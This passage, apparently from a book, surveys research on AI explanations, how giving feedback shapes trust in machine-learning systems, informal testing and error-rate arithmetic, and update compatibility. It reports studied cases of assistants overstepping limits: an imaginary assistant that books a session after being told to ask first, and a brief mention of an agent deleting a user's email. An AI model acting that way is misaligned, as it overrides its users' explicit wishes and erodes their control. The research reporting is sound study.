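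An explanation can pass this test without being useful. A filter could replace a threat with "Nice video!" and would no doubt reverse its decision, but its owner would learn nothing about the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how close the rewritten input is to the original. Its third measure is how far the changes overlap with the words that people had marked as reasons for the answer. This overlap reflects whether the model relies on evidence a person would accept, so a filter that really did rely on "Texas" could give a perfectly faithful explanation and still score badly.

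*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that tests of this kind don't suit language models because the tests assume a model treats similar inputs similarly. Language models can change their answers because of spacing, capital letters or punctuation. So if replacing "Texas" with "Ohio" reverses a decision, the state may have mattered, or the decision may have been so borderline that any edit would have reversed it. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse.

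The objection is a good reason to add a comparison to the tests, but not to abandon them. If harmless edits, such as an extra space, reverse 10% of a filter's decisions and changing the name of the state reverses 40%, the state affects decisions far more than the filter's general instability can explain. If harmless edits also reversed 40%, the owner would have found a worse problem, because no stated reason could explain decisions that depend on an extra space.

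An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for checking a single answer. A model might solve a puzzle one way and justify the solution another way, but the justification would be just as good if a person could verify it. The owner of a filter also needs to predict what it will do with the next thousand comments, and a reason that played no part in the filter's decision on one comment doesn't help them do that.

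### What it costs to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. Its main example is a maze. If an AI only states that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, they can check in a few seconds whether it runs through a wall, which is much faster than finding a path themselves.

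Most explanations don't let people check the AI's answer. If a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the highlight may be accurate, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find out that the writer hated the film. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons in which an AI advised people and explained its advice. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. In one of the 21, people had to detect toxic comments, and the explanation highlighted the important words.

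The pattern may look neater than it is, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and their theory could have influenced their decision in borderline cases. Experiments that deliberately vary how hard it is to check provide a better test.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five such experiments with 731 people. They start from the idea that people weigh effort against reward. In its simplest form, it's worth checking a decision if

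*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that it is wrong, *v* is how much the person values catching the mistake, and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose the owner of a filter would spend 30 seconds to rescue a welcome comment, and one removal in ten is wrong. Checking a removal is then worth up to three seconds of their time. If an explanation takes five seconds to read, they'll skip it, and this isn't laziness. If the filter improves until only one removal in fifty is wrong, checking is worth just over half a second.

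Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. The path crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the explanation reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no difference in small and medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the explanation had to save people more effort than predicted before it changed their behaviour.

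In the other experiments, the easier a path was to check, the less people relied on wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") helped less than a drawn line. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, and they put a higher price on explanations that were easy to use or came with harder mazes. These results fit the account well. But a drawn path is close to a proof, and few real decisions come with anything similar. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong path contained a visible mistake, whereas a language model can give a wrong answer with no obvious flaw in its reasoning.

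*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, August 2026) describes a design meant to make such reasoning easier to check. A model divided its solution to a school maths problem into steps, each containing everything needed to verify it. Users could click a step to highlight the earlier ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could write a correction at that point, and the model would keep the steps before it and redo the rest.

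Eighty people used either this version or ordinary step-by-step text on four problems, two of which the model had got wrong. Those with the new layout rated it significantly easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary text. Only 13 of 37 recognised any mistake, compared with 24 of 43, and their corrections led to a right answer 36% of the time, compared with 60%. The differences in judgement and in successful corrections were not statistically significant, so the layout may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped people judge or correct the answers.

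This seems to count against the idea that explanations help if people can check them, but the new solutions were also about three times as long, because every step had to repeat its context. Each step may have been easier to verify while the whole solution took more work, and Schröppel suggests that the length may have cancelled out the benefit. The experiment didn't measure mental effort, so it can't settle this. It does show that people can find a system easier to use without getting better at finding its mistakes.

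Palod and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the account. The researchers chose problems that participants couldn't check, yet people with explanations were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps a reader can spot a dubious step without being able to solve the problem, which would be a partial check, or perhaps the difference was chance. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, as one would expect if the account is right.

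Ghai and colleagues' result about trust doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's claim, which is limited to individual decisions. Although a bar chart can't prove that someone earns more than $80,000, it can show that a model gives marriage far too much weight, which is a reason to distrust its predictions about other people too. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may help with this kind of judgement.

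The owner of a comment filter needs help checking the hundreds of removals they will never open. Explaining each one only gives them more to read, and reading a short comment is often quicker than reading the reason for removing it. The software could instead group the removals by reason and show that 40 of them came from the word "Texas", which would let the owner check 40 decisions at a glance. Such a list would be accurate for the rule-based filter that Wang and colleagues built, because the matching phrase causes the removal. If a language model wrote the reasons, the list could put 40 removals under "threat" when the comments had only the word "Texas" in common.

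## How giving feedback changes trust

Correcting a filter may change how much its owner trusts it, even if the filter ignores every correction, because the owner looks harder at its mistakes and may expect the corrections to improve it. Some experiments found that giving feedback increased trust, while others found that it reduced trust. Most of them used systems that never learned, because if people trusted a system more after teaching it and it had also improved, researchers couldn't tell whether the teaching or the improvement had raised their trust.

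### Drawing boxes around faces

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had actually placed the boxes by hand and put mistakes in 18 of the pictures. Some boxes surrounded things that weren't faces, and some faces had no box. All participants said whether the boxes in each picture were right. About half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the program would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 pictures, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. They told the others that their answers would go to the research team at the end.

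The program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust in the improving program and lower it in the others, because studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their suggestions and less if the leader ignores them.

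Participants with the improving program noticed the trend and rated its progress higher than the others rated theirs, but their trust was not significantly higher. By the last round, one program was right 90% of the time and another only 70%, a difference that should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use a program on the next 30 pictures. Every participant had seen 18 mistakes in total, so they may have been judging the session as a whole.

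Among the people who made corrections, those whose program improved were also more inclined than those whose program stayed the same to agree that it used their input correctly, although the program used none of their input in either case. The people who trained a scripted dog made a similar mistake, and someone who corrects a filter just before a quiet week could do the same.

### Sorting the boss's email

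Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) that feedback could also raise trust. They recruited 180 people for each of two experiments and asked them to imagine using a program to sort their boss's email into hockey and baseball, the same topics EluciDebug's users had worked on. The program in the first experiment had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate on test emails left out of its training. The one in the second had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

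Each person reviewed 20 emails. The weak program got five wrong, and the strong program got two wrong. A third of the participants gave the program no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its answers, and a third named the three words that should determine the answer for each email. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced the program.

With the weak program, both kinds of feedback raised trust and explanations lowered it, so trust was lowest when people saw explanations but could not give feedback. A program that has learned from 16 emails can highlight words that fit both sports equally well, which makes its weakness obvious. With the strong program, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear effect on its own. But people who had to name words without seeing the program's choices trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations.

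Participants trusted the strong program more overall (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the weak one). Feedback may have narrowed this gap. It raised trust in the weak program, which was wrong a quarter of the time, and one form of feedback lowered trust in the strong program, which was rarely wrong.

The timing of the ratings may explain what looks like poor calibration. Smith-Renner and colleagues told people who gave feedback that the program would learn from it after the 20 emails, then asked for their ratings, so these people thought they were rating a program that had just improved. It hadn't, but the researchers later applied each person's feedback to find out what effect it would have had.

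| | Accuracy before | With corrected labels | With chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak program | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong program | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The additional trust in the weak program was reasonable, because the feedback would have eliminated at least three in ten of its mistakes. Twenty new labels would have more than doubled its training set of 16, while adding little to the strong program's 200. Participants had no evidence of this difference, however, and expected similar improvement from both programs. On a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", they rated the weak program's future performance 5.2 and the strong program's 5.0.

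Many people expected the program to improve even though they had given it no feedback. In the first experiment, 76% of those who had chosen words expected it to do better on new emails, as did 59% of those who had corrected labels and 47% of those who had done neither. When the researchers showed people an email the program had got wrong, 53% of those who had given no feedback thought the program would now get it right. One explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only 13% pointed out that the program had nothing to learn from. Everyone had to tell the researchers the correct topic of each email, so some of the others may have assumed that the program would receive those answers.

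Hardly any participants expected the program to get worse at anything. For emails like those it had already sorted correctly, they predicted a mistake in only 4 of 712 cases, although an update can break something that used to work. Someone with this belief who owns a rule-based filter could keep waiting for it to improve on its own, even though it won't change unless they change it.

### The faces again, and then textbooks

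Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tried to explain why feedback lowers trust in some studies and raises it in others. They ran three experiments with programs that were right 80% of the time and never learned.

The first experiment used the face pictures again. In the 2020 study, the people who drew boxes were also the ones who thought the program was learning, so either the drawing or the belief could have caused the drop in trust. This time, some people drew boxes without being told that the program would learn, and others were told it would learn but only had to say whether it was right about each picture. Being told that the program would learn made no detectable difference to trust. This counts against the idea that people lose trust because they feel ignored, although participants were only mildly convinced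 that the program used their feedback (4.7 out of 7).

The paper's introduction says that people who drew boxes trusted the program less and thought it significantly less accurate, but its results don't support either claim. Trust did not differ significantly, and the difference in estimated accuracy just missed significance. Drawing boxes had only one significant effect, which was to give people a more negative view of how the program had changed over the session.

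The experiment wasn't an independent repeat either, because two of its four groups were participants from the 2020 experiment. Still, it doesn't refute the earlier result, because a fresh experiment of its size (107 participants) would miss an effect on trust as large as the one in 2020 about a third of the time. The evidence that correcting faces lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the original experiment.

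In the other two experiments, 144 crowdworkers and then 94 computing students read passages from textbooks. A program classified each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced the result. One group gave no feedback. A second corrected the classifications and rated the highlighted words, and a third did the same but also replaced highlighted words with their own. In neither experiment did feedback significantly affect participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

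Both times, though, people in all groups thought the program was becoming more accurate. With the faces, people had thought it was becoming less accurate. Its real accuracy was 80% in every round of all three experiments. The later textbook passages might have made the program look better, so the researchers varied the order of the passages in the last experiment, but people still thought the program was improving.

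### Memorable errors, effort and taste

The results so far don't follow a simple pattern. "No difference" in the table means no significant difference from the comparison group.

| What people corrected | Trust | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around faces, 2020 | Lower | Lower |
| Boxes around faces, 2026 | No difference | No difference |
| Labels, weak email program | Higher | No difference |
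| Words, weak email program | Higher | Lower |
| Labels, strong email program | No difference | No difference |
| Words, strong email program, no explanations | Lower | No difference |
| Labels or words, textbook passages | No difference | No difference |

Honeycutt and colleagues originally suggested that correcting mistakes makes them memorable. People only need to glance at a picture the system got right, but they have to delete or draw boxes on one it got wrong, so they may remember the failures better than the successes. This could also explain why the textbook experiments found no effect. People who chose words in those experiments did so whether the system's decision was right or wrong, so the work wouldn't have made the mistakes stand out.

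The result for the weak email program is harder to explain this way. People who gave feedback chose words for all of its emails too, but they still had a lower opinion of its ability to tell the two sports apart than people who gave no feedback. None of the experiments tested memory directly, for instance by showing people some of the pictures again and asking what the program had done with them.

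Another odd result is that the people who chose words trusted the weak program more but thought it less able. The wording of the statements about trust and accuracy may explain this. The first was about what people *would* trust the program to do with their boss's emails, and the second was about what it *is* able to do. Someone who had spent 20 minutes finding better words than the program's might well think poorly of its present ability but still hope it would improve. However, both statements came at the same point in the session, so this explanation works only if people read them differently.

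Effort is another possible cause, though it can't be the only one. People may resent a program that makes work for them, and choosing three words for every email must be tedious when the program is nearly always right. Trust in the strong program fell when people had to do this without explanations, but the same work raised trust in the weak program and made no difference with the textbook passages.

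In 2026 Honeycutt and colleagues favoured a third explanation, that feedback lowers trust when there is only one right answer. A picture either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting the boxes feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program to think as you do.

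This explanation fits their own experiments but not the emails. Whether an email is about hockey is as factual as whether a picture contains a face, yet correcting the email labels raised trust in the weak program. The topics of the textbook passages were factual too. People who gave no feedback on the passages also imagined that the program was improving, so that impression can't have come from shaping it to their taste. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity on its own and that only the textbook program explained its decisions. A better test would give everyone the same comments and the same screen, but have some people correct a filter for comments that name a certain politician and others correct a filter for comments they dislike.

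The timing of the promised update may also matter. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants gave their ratings before they could see whether their feedback had worked, so hope could explain their higher trust in the weak email program. People correcting the face program saw two more rounds of mistakes after their first corrections. Disappointment is a weaker explanation for their lower trust, because the drop did not depend on whether the program improved.

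These experiments all had people respond to every case, but the owner of a comment filter usually corrects only what annoys them. In the calmer feed described earlier, the filter missed about 16 unwanted comments and wrongly removed about 88 welcome ones. The owner sees and corrects only the 16. If correcting mistakes makes them memorable, the owner will remember the filter as too lenient and may make it stricter, even though it already removes more than five welcome comments for every unwanted one it misses.

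### Control over an imperfect forecast

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then choose the human, even if they have seen the algorithm do better.

People are more willing to use a model they know is imperfect when they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Most of them had to choose between making their own forecasts and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% did when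 they could overrule half of the forecasts.

How much people could adjust the model hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. On average, people who chose the model used only about half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. People who were allowed to adjust the model made better forecasts, because more of them used a model that was better at the task than they were.

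Letting people adjust forecasts by two points makes many more of them use the forecasts, though it can reduce the average error only from 17.5 points to 15.5 at best. The increased use was helpful here because the model was good. But people were also more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, if they could modify them. An owner might similarly accept a poor filter because it has a slider for strictness.

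The effect can last even after people get bad news about their performance. In a third experiment, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought more highly of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

Adjusting a forecast isn't teaching, because the model doesn't change. The owner of a filter has the same kind of control when they restore a single comment, whether or not the filter learns from it, and they immediately get the comment they wanted. The people who corrected faces got only more pictures, which may be part of why their trust didn't rise.

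### Delegating to an agent they had taught

Chhibber, Goh and Law (2022), in *Teachable Conversational Agents for Crowdwork*, tested whether people would hand over paid work to an agent they had taught. Eighty crowdworkers sorted eight news articles by topic while chatting with an agent called Kai. Half of them taught Kai by answering its questions, such as which words in an article were relevant. The researchers told the other half that trustworthy workers like themselves had already trained Kai. Everyone could then sort 12 more articles for 17 cents per correct answer, and delegate as many of these to Kai as they liked.

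Of the 40 teachers, 25 delegated at least some of the 12 articles, and 11 of those delegated all of them. In the other group, 19 delegated at least some and 4 delegated all. The six-person difference in how many delegated any articles could easily be chance, but the teachers also delegated significantly more articles and scored about half a point higher on a trust questionnaire.

Kai had learned nothing from its teachers. The software raised Kai's accuracy as they worked through the articles, until it matched that of the version the other group used. Yet several teachers gave their own teaching as the reason for delegating, and one wrote, "I think that I taught the agent well". This trust was unwarranted, because Kai would have performed just as well if they had taught it badly. Other teachers were more sceptical, and one noticed that the agent only seemed to agree with whatever the teacher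 said.

Something other than teaching may explain the difference. The teachers watched Kai improve, whereas the other group's version performed at the same level throughout. If Kai's final accuracy was 90%, for example, it would have been only 45% accurate halfway through the lesson. The teachers may have delegated more because they saw this progress, or because the other group knew less about how its version had learned. Separating these explanations would require a third group that watched someone else teach the same improving agent.

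### Losing trust and regaining it

Teachers also give standing instructions, and an assistant can break one while doing everything else correctly. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had 30 people read logs of an imaginary assistant's week and rate their trust in it from 1 to 5 after days two, four and seven. In one example, a user taking a language class told the assistant, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." The assistant asked first on day two, and the user repeated the instruction on day three. On day four the assistant booked a session and set a reminder without asking, then reported what it had done. The slot was free and the booking caused no problems.

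On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes in this way, and rose by 1.27 when it started respecting them again. When the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants considered its last action appropriate, rating it 4.71.

It can be reasonable for trust to recover slowly after a mistake. Suppose an assistant that still has the instruction to ask before booking does so 99% of the time, while one that has lost it asks half the time. A user who is 90% sure that the assistant has the instruction should be only 15% sure after it makes one booking without asking. If it asks the next time, that rises to just 26%, because an assistant without the instruction would often ask too. It would have to ask six times in a row before the user could be 90% sure again.

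Trust should recover faster if the user finds the cause and fixes it, for instance by putting a lost instruction back into the assistant's memory, but Oh and colleagues didn't test this. Their participants also judged a story rather than a real breach. A real breach can do far more harm than an unwanted 15-minute calendar entry, as Summer Yue found when an agent deleted her email.

Developers who use language models in place of human judges could miss this loss of trust. When Oh and colleagues had models rate how much users would trust different agents, the ratings depended mostly on how well the agents did the work, and much less on whether they had acted without the approval their users wanted.

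### What trust ratings leave out

The people who corrected faces or sorted the imaginary boss's email didn't have to act on the program's answers, so their ratings show trust but not reliance. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) lists ways to measure reliance, such as how often people agree with a system or change their minds after seeing its advice. Dietvorst et al. and Chhibber et al. measured it by offering people money for correct answers and letting them choose who would do the work.

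A trust rating doesn't show which decisions someone would accept. Two people might both rate their comment filter 5 out of 7, even though one checks every friend's comment it removes and the other never checks. The rating also doesn't show whether their trust is too high or too low, because 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. People's estimates of the filter's accuracy are more useful for this, since researchers can compare them with its actual accuracy.

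The wording of a questionnaire can also skew a trust score. Honeycutt and colleagues based theirs on three statements, including that it is easy to follow what the system does. Someone might agree with that statement more after using a system for a while without becoming more willing to rely on it.

Measuring how often people accept a system's decisions doesn't show whether they accept the right ones. If a filter makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right, and its owner accepts 80, the owner may have accepted all the right ones, or 64 right and 16 wrong, as would happen on average by choosing at random. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count the right and wrong decisions people accept separately.

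What people say can also change without their behaviour changing. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes several ways people can fail to learn from evidence about an AI's performance. Their stated beliefs may change too little or not at all, or they may revise their stated beliefs but keep relying on the AI as before. A questionnaire would record this last failure as a success.

"Feedback" can mean the information a teacher gives a machine or the information people get about whether an AI was right. There is better evidence that the second kind helps people rely on a system to the right degree. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with language models that gave good or bad advice. Those who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to how reliable the model was. Without that information, people trusted the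 models highly, even if they had never used one. Reliance fell to around chance level only when people were already very confident in their own answer and learned that the model was consistently unhelpful.

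## How a teacher can test what was learned

A teacher can test a system to find out how often it is right, but people without machine-learning training often settle for a single percentage or a few informal trials.

### Stopping at a good percentage

Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, interviewed 14 non-experts building models for their own purposes, including a botanist and an artist who made wearable robots. They also interviewed 10 professional consultants and surveyed another 98 non-experts. Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and most considered the job done once the figure was good enough. None mentioned overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Some put a model to use because its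 accuracy "looked good", unaware that it probably had problems of this kind.

Accuracy is especially misleading when few comments are unwanted. If 35 of 1,000 comments are unwanted, a filter that removes nothing is 96.5% accurate. A filter that catches 24 of the 35 but wrongly removes 20 welcome comments is only slightly more accurate, at 96.9%.

None of the 14 interviewees doubted that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did. The consultants thought clients' trust depended on how involved the clients had been in building the model. The consultants expected models to fail for no obvious reason, and watched a new one closely for weeks after putting it to use.

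Most of these non-experts were trained software engineers, and only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program. People with no technical background may well test even less. However, Yang and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not measure the models' performance. Informal standards were sometimes good enough. One man taught a model to recognise household noises, such as the ding of his microwave. It worked only in his home, but he didn't need it anywhere else.

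### Trying the system out

Trying out a system can reveal faults that an accuracy score doesn't show. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, studied seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist as they taught a computer to respond to musical gestures. The software could calculate accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the teaching examples, trains on the rest and tests on those set aside. People could also make a gesture and see or hear what the computer did. The students did this an average of 4.8 times per task and used cross-validation only once. The composers never used cross-validation.

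The cellist taught the computer to recognise aspects of her bowing, such as direction and speed, and rated each version from 1 to 10 after trying it out. She trained at least three versions for six of these aspects. For four of the six, versions with higher cross-validation accuracy tended to get lower ratings (the correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.74). In one early set of examples, every example of one class had the wrong label. In other cases, she had probably varied something easier to recognise along with her bowing, such as which string she played, and the computer had learned that instead. Playing exposed these faults, but cross-validation could not, because the examples it set aside had the same faults. After she corrected the examples, she gave all four classifiers a 10.

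The correlations are imprecise because there were so few versions of each classifier, and the ratings are opinions rather than counts of mistakes. But the faults did exist, and they explain how a bad classifier could get a high score.

Direct trials suited the cellist because she could make any gesture she would later use. The owner of a comment filter can type in invented comments, but strangers will write the real ones. The musicians could also adapt to the computer, whereas commenters won't change their wording to suit a filter. Twelve of the students changed their minds about which gestures to use after seeing what their models did.

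Many people now judge language models in a similar way, which *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) calls "vibe-testing". They try a model on tasks from their own work, compare two models side by side, or repeat a prompt to see whether the answer changes. A few trials can reveal a fault, but it takes many more to show that faults are rare.

### What twenty right answers prove

If a system gets a share *p* of all cases wrong, the probability that it gets *n* random cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

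*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With any higher error rate, a run of *n* right answers would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Right answers in a row, with no mistakes | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A teacher who sees a filter classify twenty comments correctly, with no mistakes, can't rule out at 95% confidence that it gets one comment in eight wrong. For longer runs of *n* correct answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is close to 3 divided by *n*.

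If the system makes a mistake, the teacher has to count it. One mistake in 59 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 5% to about 8%, and getting it back below 5% takes 93 trials in total, with no further mistakes. Restarting the test after each failure makes a bad filter more likely to pass. A filter with a 14% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing any one test of 20 comments, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

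People can also make too much of a single failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people new to writing prompts threw out potentially good ones after one bad result, although their software supported systematic testing. Even a filter that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten comments.

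Which comments the owner checks also matters. In the calmer feed described earlier, the filter removed about 122 of 1,000 comments, 88 of them wrongly, and missed 16 of the 50 unwanted ones. A random check of 20 comments from the whole feed would have an 11% chance of missing every mistake. A random check of just three removed comments would have about a 2% chance.

Missed comments are harder to find this way because the 16 are scattered among the 878 that the filter kept. An owner who read 59 of the kept comments would have about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes, even though the filter misses about a third of all unwanted comments. The owner would have to read more than 160 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the owner comes across these mistakes anyway while reading the feed.

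The arithmetic is valid only if the test cases are a random sample of those the system will handle, the test conditions match those in use, and the system doesn't change afterwards. Twenty comments from one angry thread are not a random sample of a year's comments, and neither are twenty that the owner made up. An owner who didn't think of sarcasm while teaching the system probably won't think of it while testing. Summer Yue's test conditions differed from those in use because her test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

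### Comments the teacher has already seen

Testing a filter on the comments used to teach it breaks the first assumption, and a teacher can do this without noticing. Suppose a teacher writes ten versions of a prompt, scores each on the same 100 comments and keeps the best. If every version is really 80% accurate, chance will move each score by about 4 points. If these chance differences are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. The comments are no longer a held-out test because the teacher used them to choose the prompt, even though the prompt doesn't contain them.

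Teaching examples can also influence the teacher's later answers, so that the system counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the word "honestly" happens to occur in three unwanted comments and no welcome ones. The filter lists it as a sign of an unwanted comment and prompts the owner to say whether it is relevant. The owner had no opinion about the word, but now recalls that people do start insults with it, and says yes. The filter treats this answer as new evidence, although it mostly reflects the same three comments.

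When a system shows a person its estimate before asking for theirs, their answer may repeat information the system already has. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2018) call this "double use of data" in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. Their correction assumes that the answer combines what the person already knew with what the system has just shown them, and tries to recover what the person already knew. In a simple version, if the system shows odds of 3 to 1 that a word is relevant and the person answers 6 to 1, their own knowledge contributed a factor of 2. If they answer 3 to 1, it contributed nothing. The correction improved the system's predictions in an experiment where 48 people judged how relevant words were to whether a text was positive or negative.

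The method depends on people combining evidence roughly as the model assumes. It would entirely discount the answer of someone who ignored the display and arrived at 3 to 1 independently. A designer could avoid this by asking for the person's opinion before showing them anything, but the person would then lose the chance to react to a mistake they hadn't thought of.

### Standards that follow the output

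A test also needs a fixed standard for what counts as right. Teachers' standards can drift while they label examples, and Shankar and colleagues found that standards also drift during testing. Their tool, EvalGen, helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. Nine professionals who worked with language models used it to test how well a model picked out the names in 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their marks.

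Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria as they graded. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs did, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. One of them also marked two outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

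A teacher who changes the standard to fit the system's behaviour can make the system appear to improve. If 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 25 contain mostly proper nouns, accepting both kinds raises the score from 60% to 85% without any change in the model. The new standard may still be better if the old one was stricter than the task required. To avoid mistaking a change of standard for an improvement, the teacher can apply the new standard to the old version's results as well.

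Other disagreements came from wording that seemed clear until people applied it to a case. All nine people had a criterion that ruled out hashtags. One person meant that the model should leave out anything named in a hashtag. Another meant that it should write "Nike" instead of "#Nike". EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and did only what the second person wanted. Marking more outputs could not help the first person, because none of the available checks did what they wanted.

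Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. Their sessions lasted about an hour, so they could not see whether people's standards would stabilise over several days. One participant advised requiring everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. That would let some of the drift happen before the test, though it wouldn't end it.

When EvalGen showed participants its results for all 100 outputs, only one person looked for mistakes output by output. The others mostly looked at the outputs that each check had rejected. Reviewing rejected outputs can reveal good ones that a check wrongly rejected, but not bad ones that every check let through. By contrast, someone who reads only their filtered feed can notice bad items that the filter let through, but not good ones that it wrongly removed.

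### Updates that break what worked

A test result applies to the version that the teacher tested. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions because she still trusts the software with those patients.

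Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Suppose an owner rewrites a filter's prompt and runs both versions on the same 100 comments.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
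| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, and the filter still gets right 72 of the 80 comments it got right before, a compatibility score of 0.9. The update fixes 13 mistakes but introduces eight new ones. The owner may have stopped checking comments like those eight because the filter always used to get them right. Participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study hardly ever expected an update to have this effect.

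Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. The workers couldn't judge the boxes themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for instance whenever a box was blue and square. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also pay for a guaranteed correct answer, for no net gain or loss. For some workers, an update halfway through the 150 boxes raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. These workers did better if the update only removed mistakes, but if it also introduced new ones, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

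A worker can earn less with a more accurate Marvin. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin is wrong accepts 80 answers out of 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin gets the blue squares right but makes 15 mistakes elsewhere, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. A worker who carries on as before still accepts 80 answers, but now 65 are right and 15 are wrong. The worker earns only 20 cents, because knowing the old Marvin's mistakes no longer helps.

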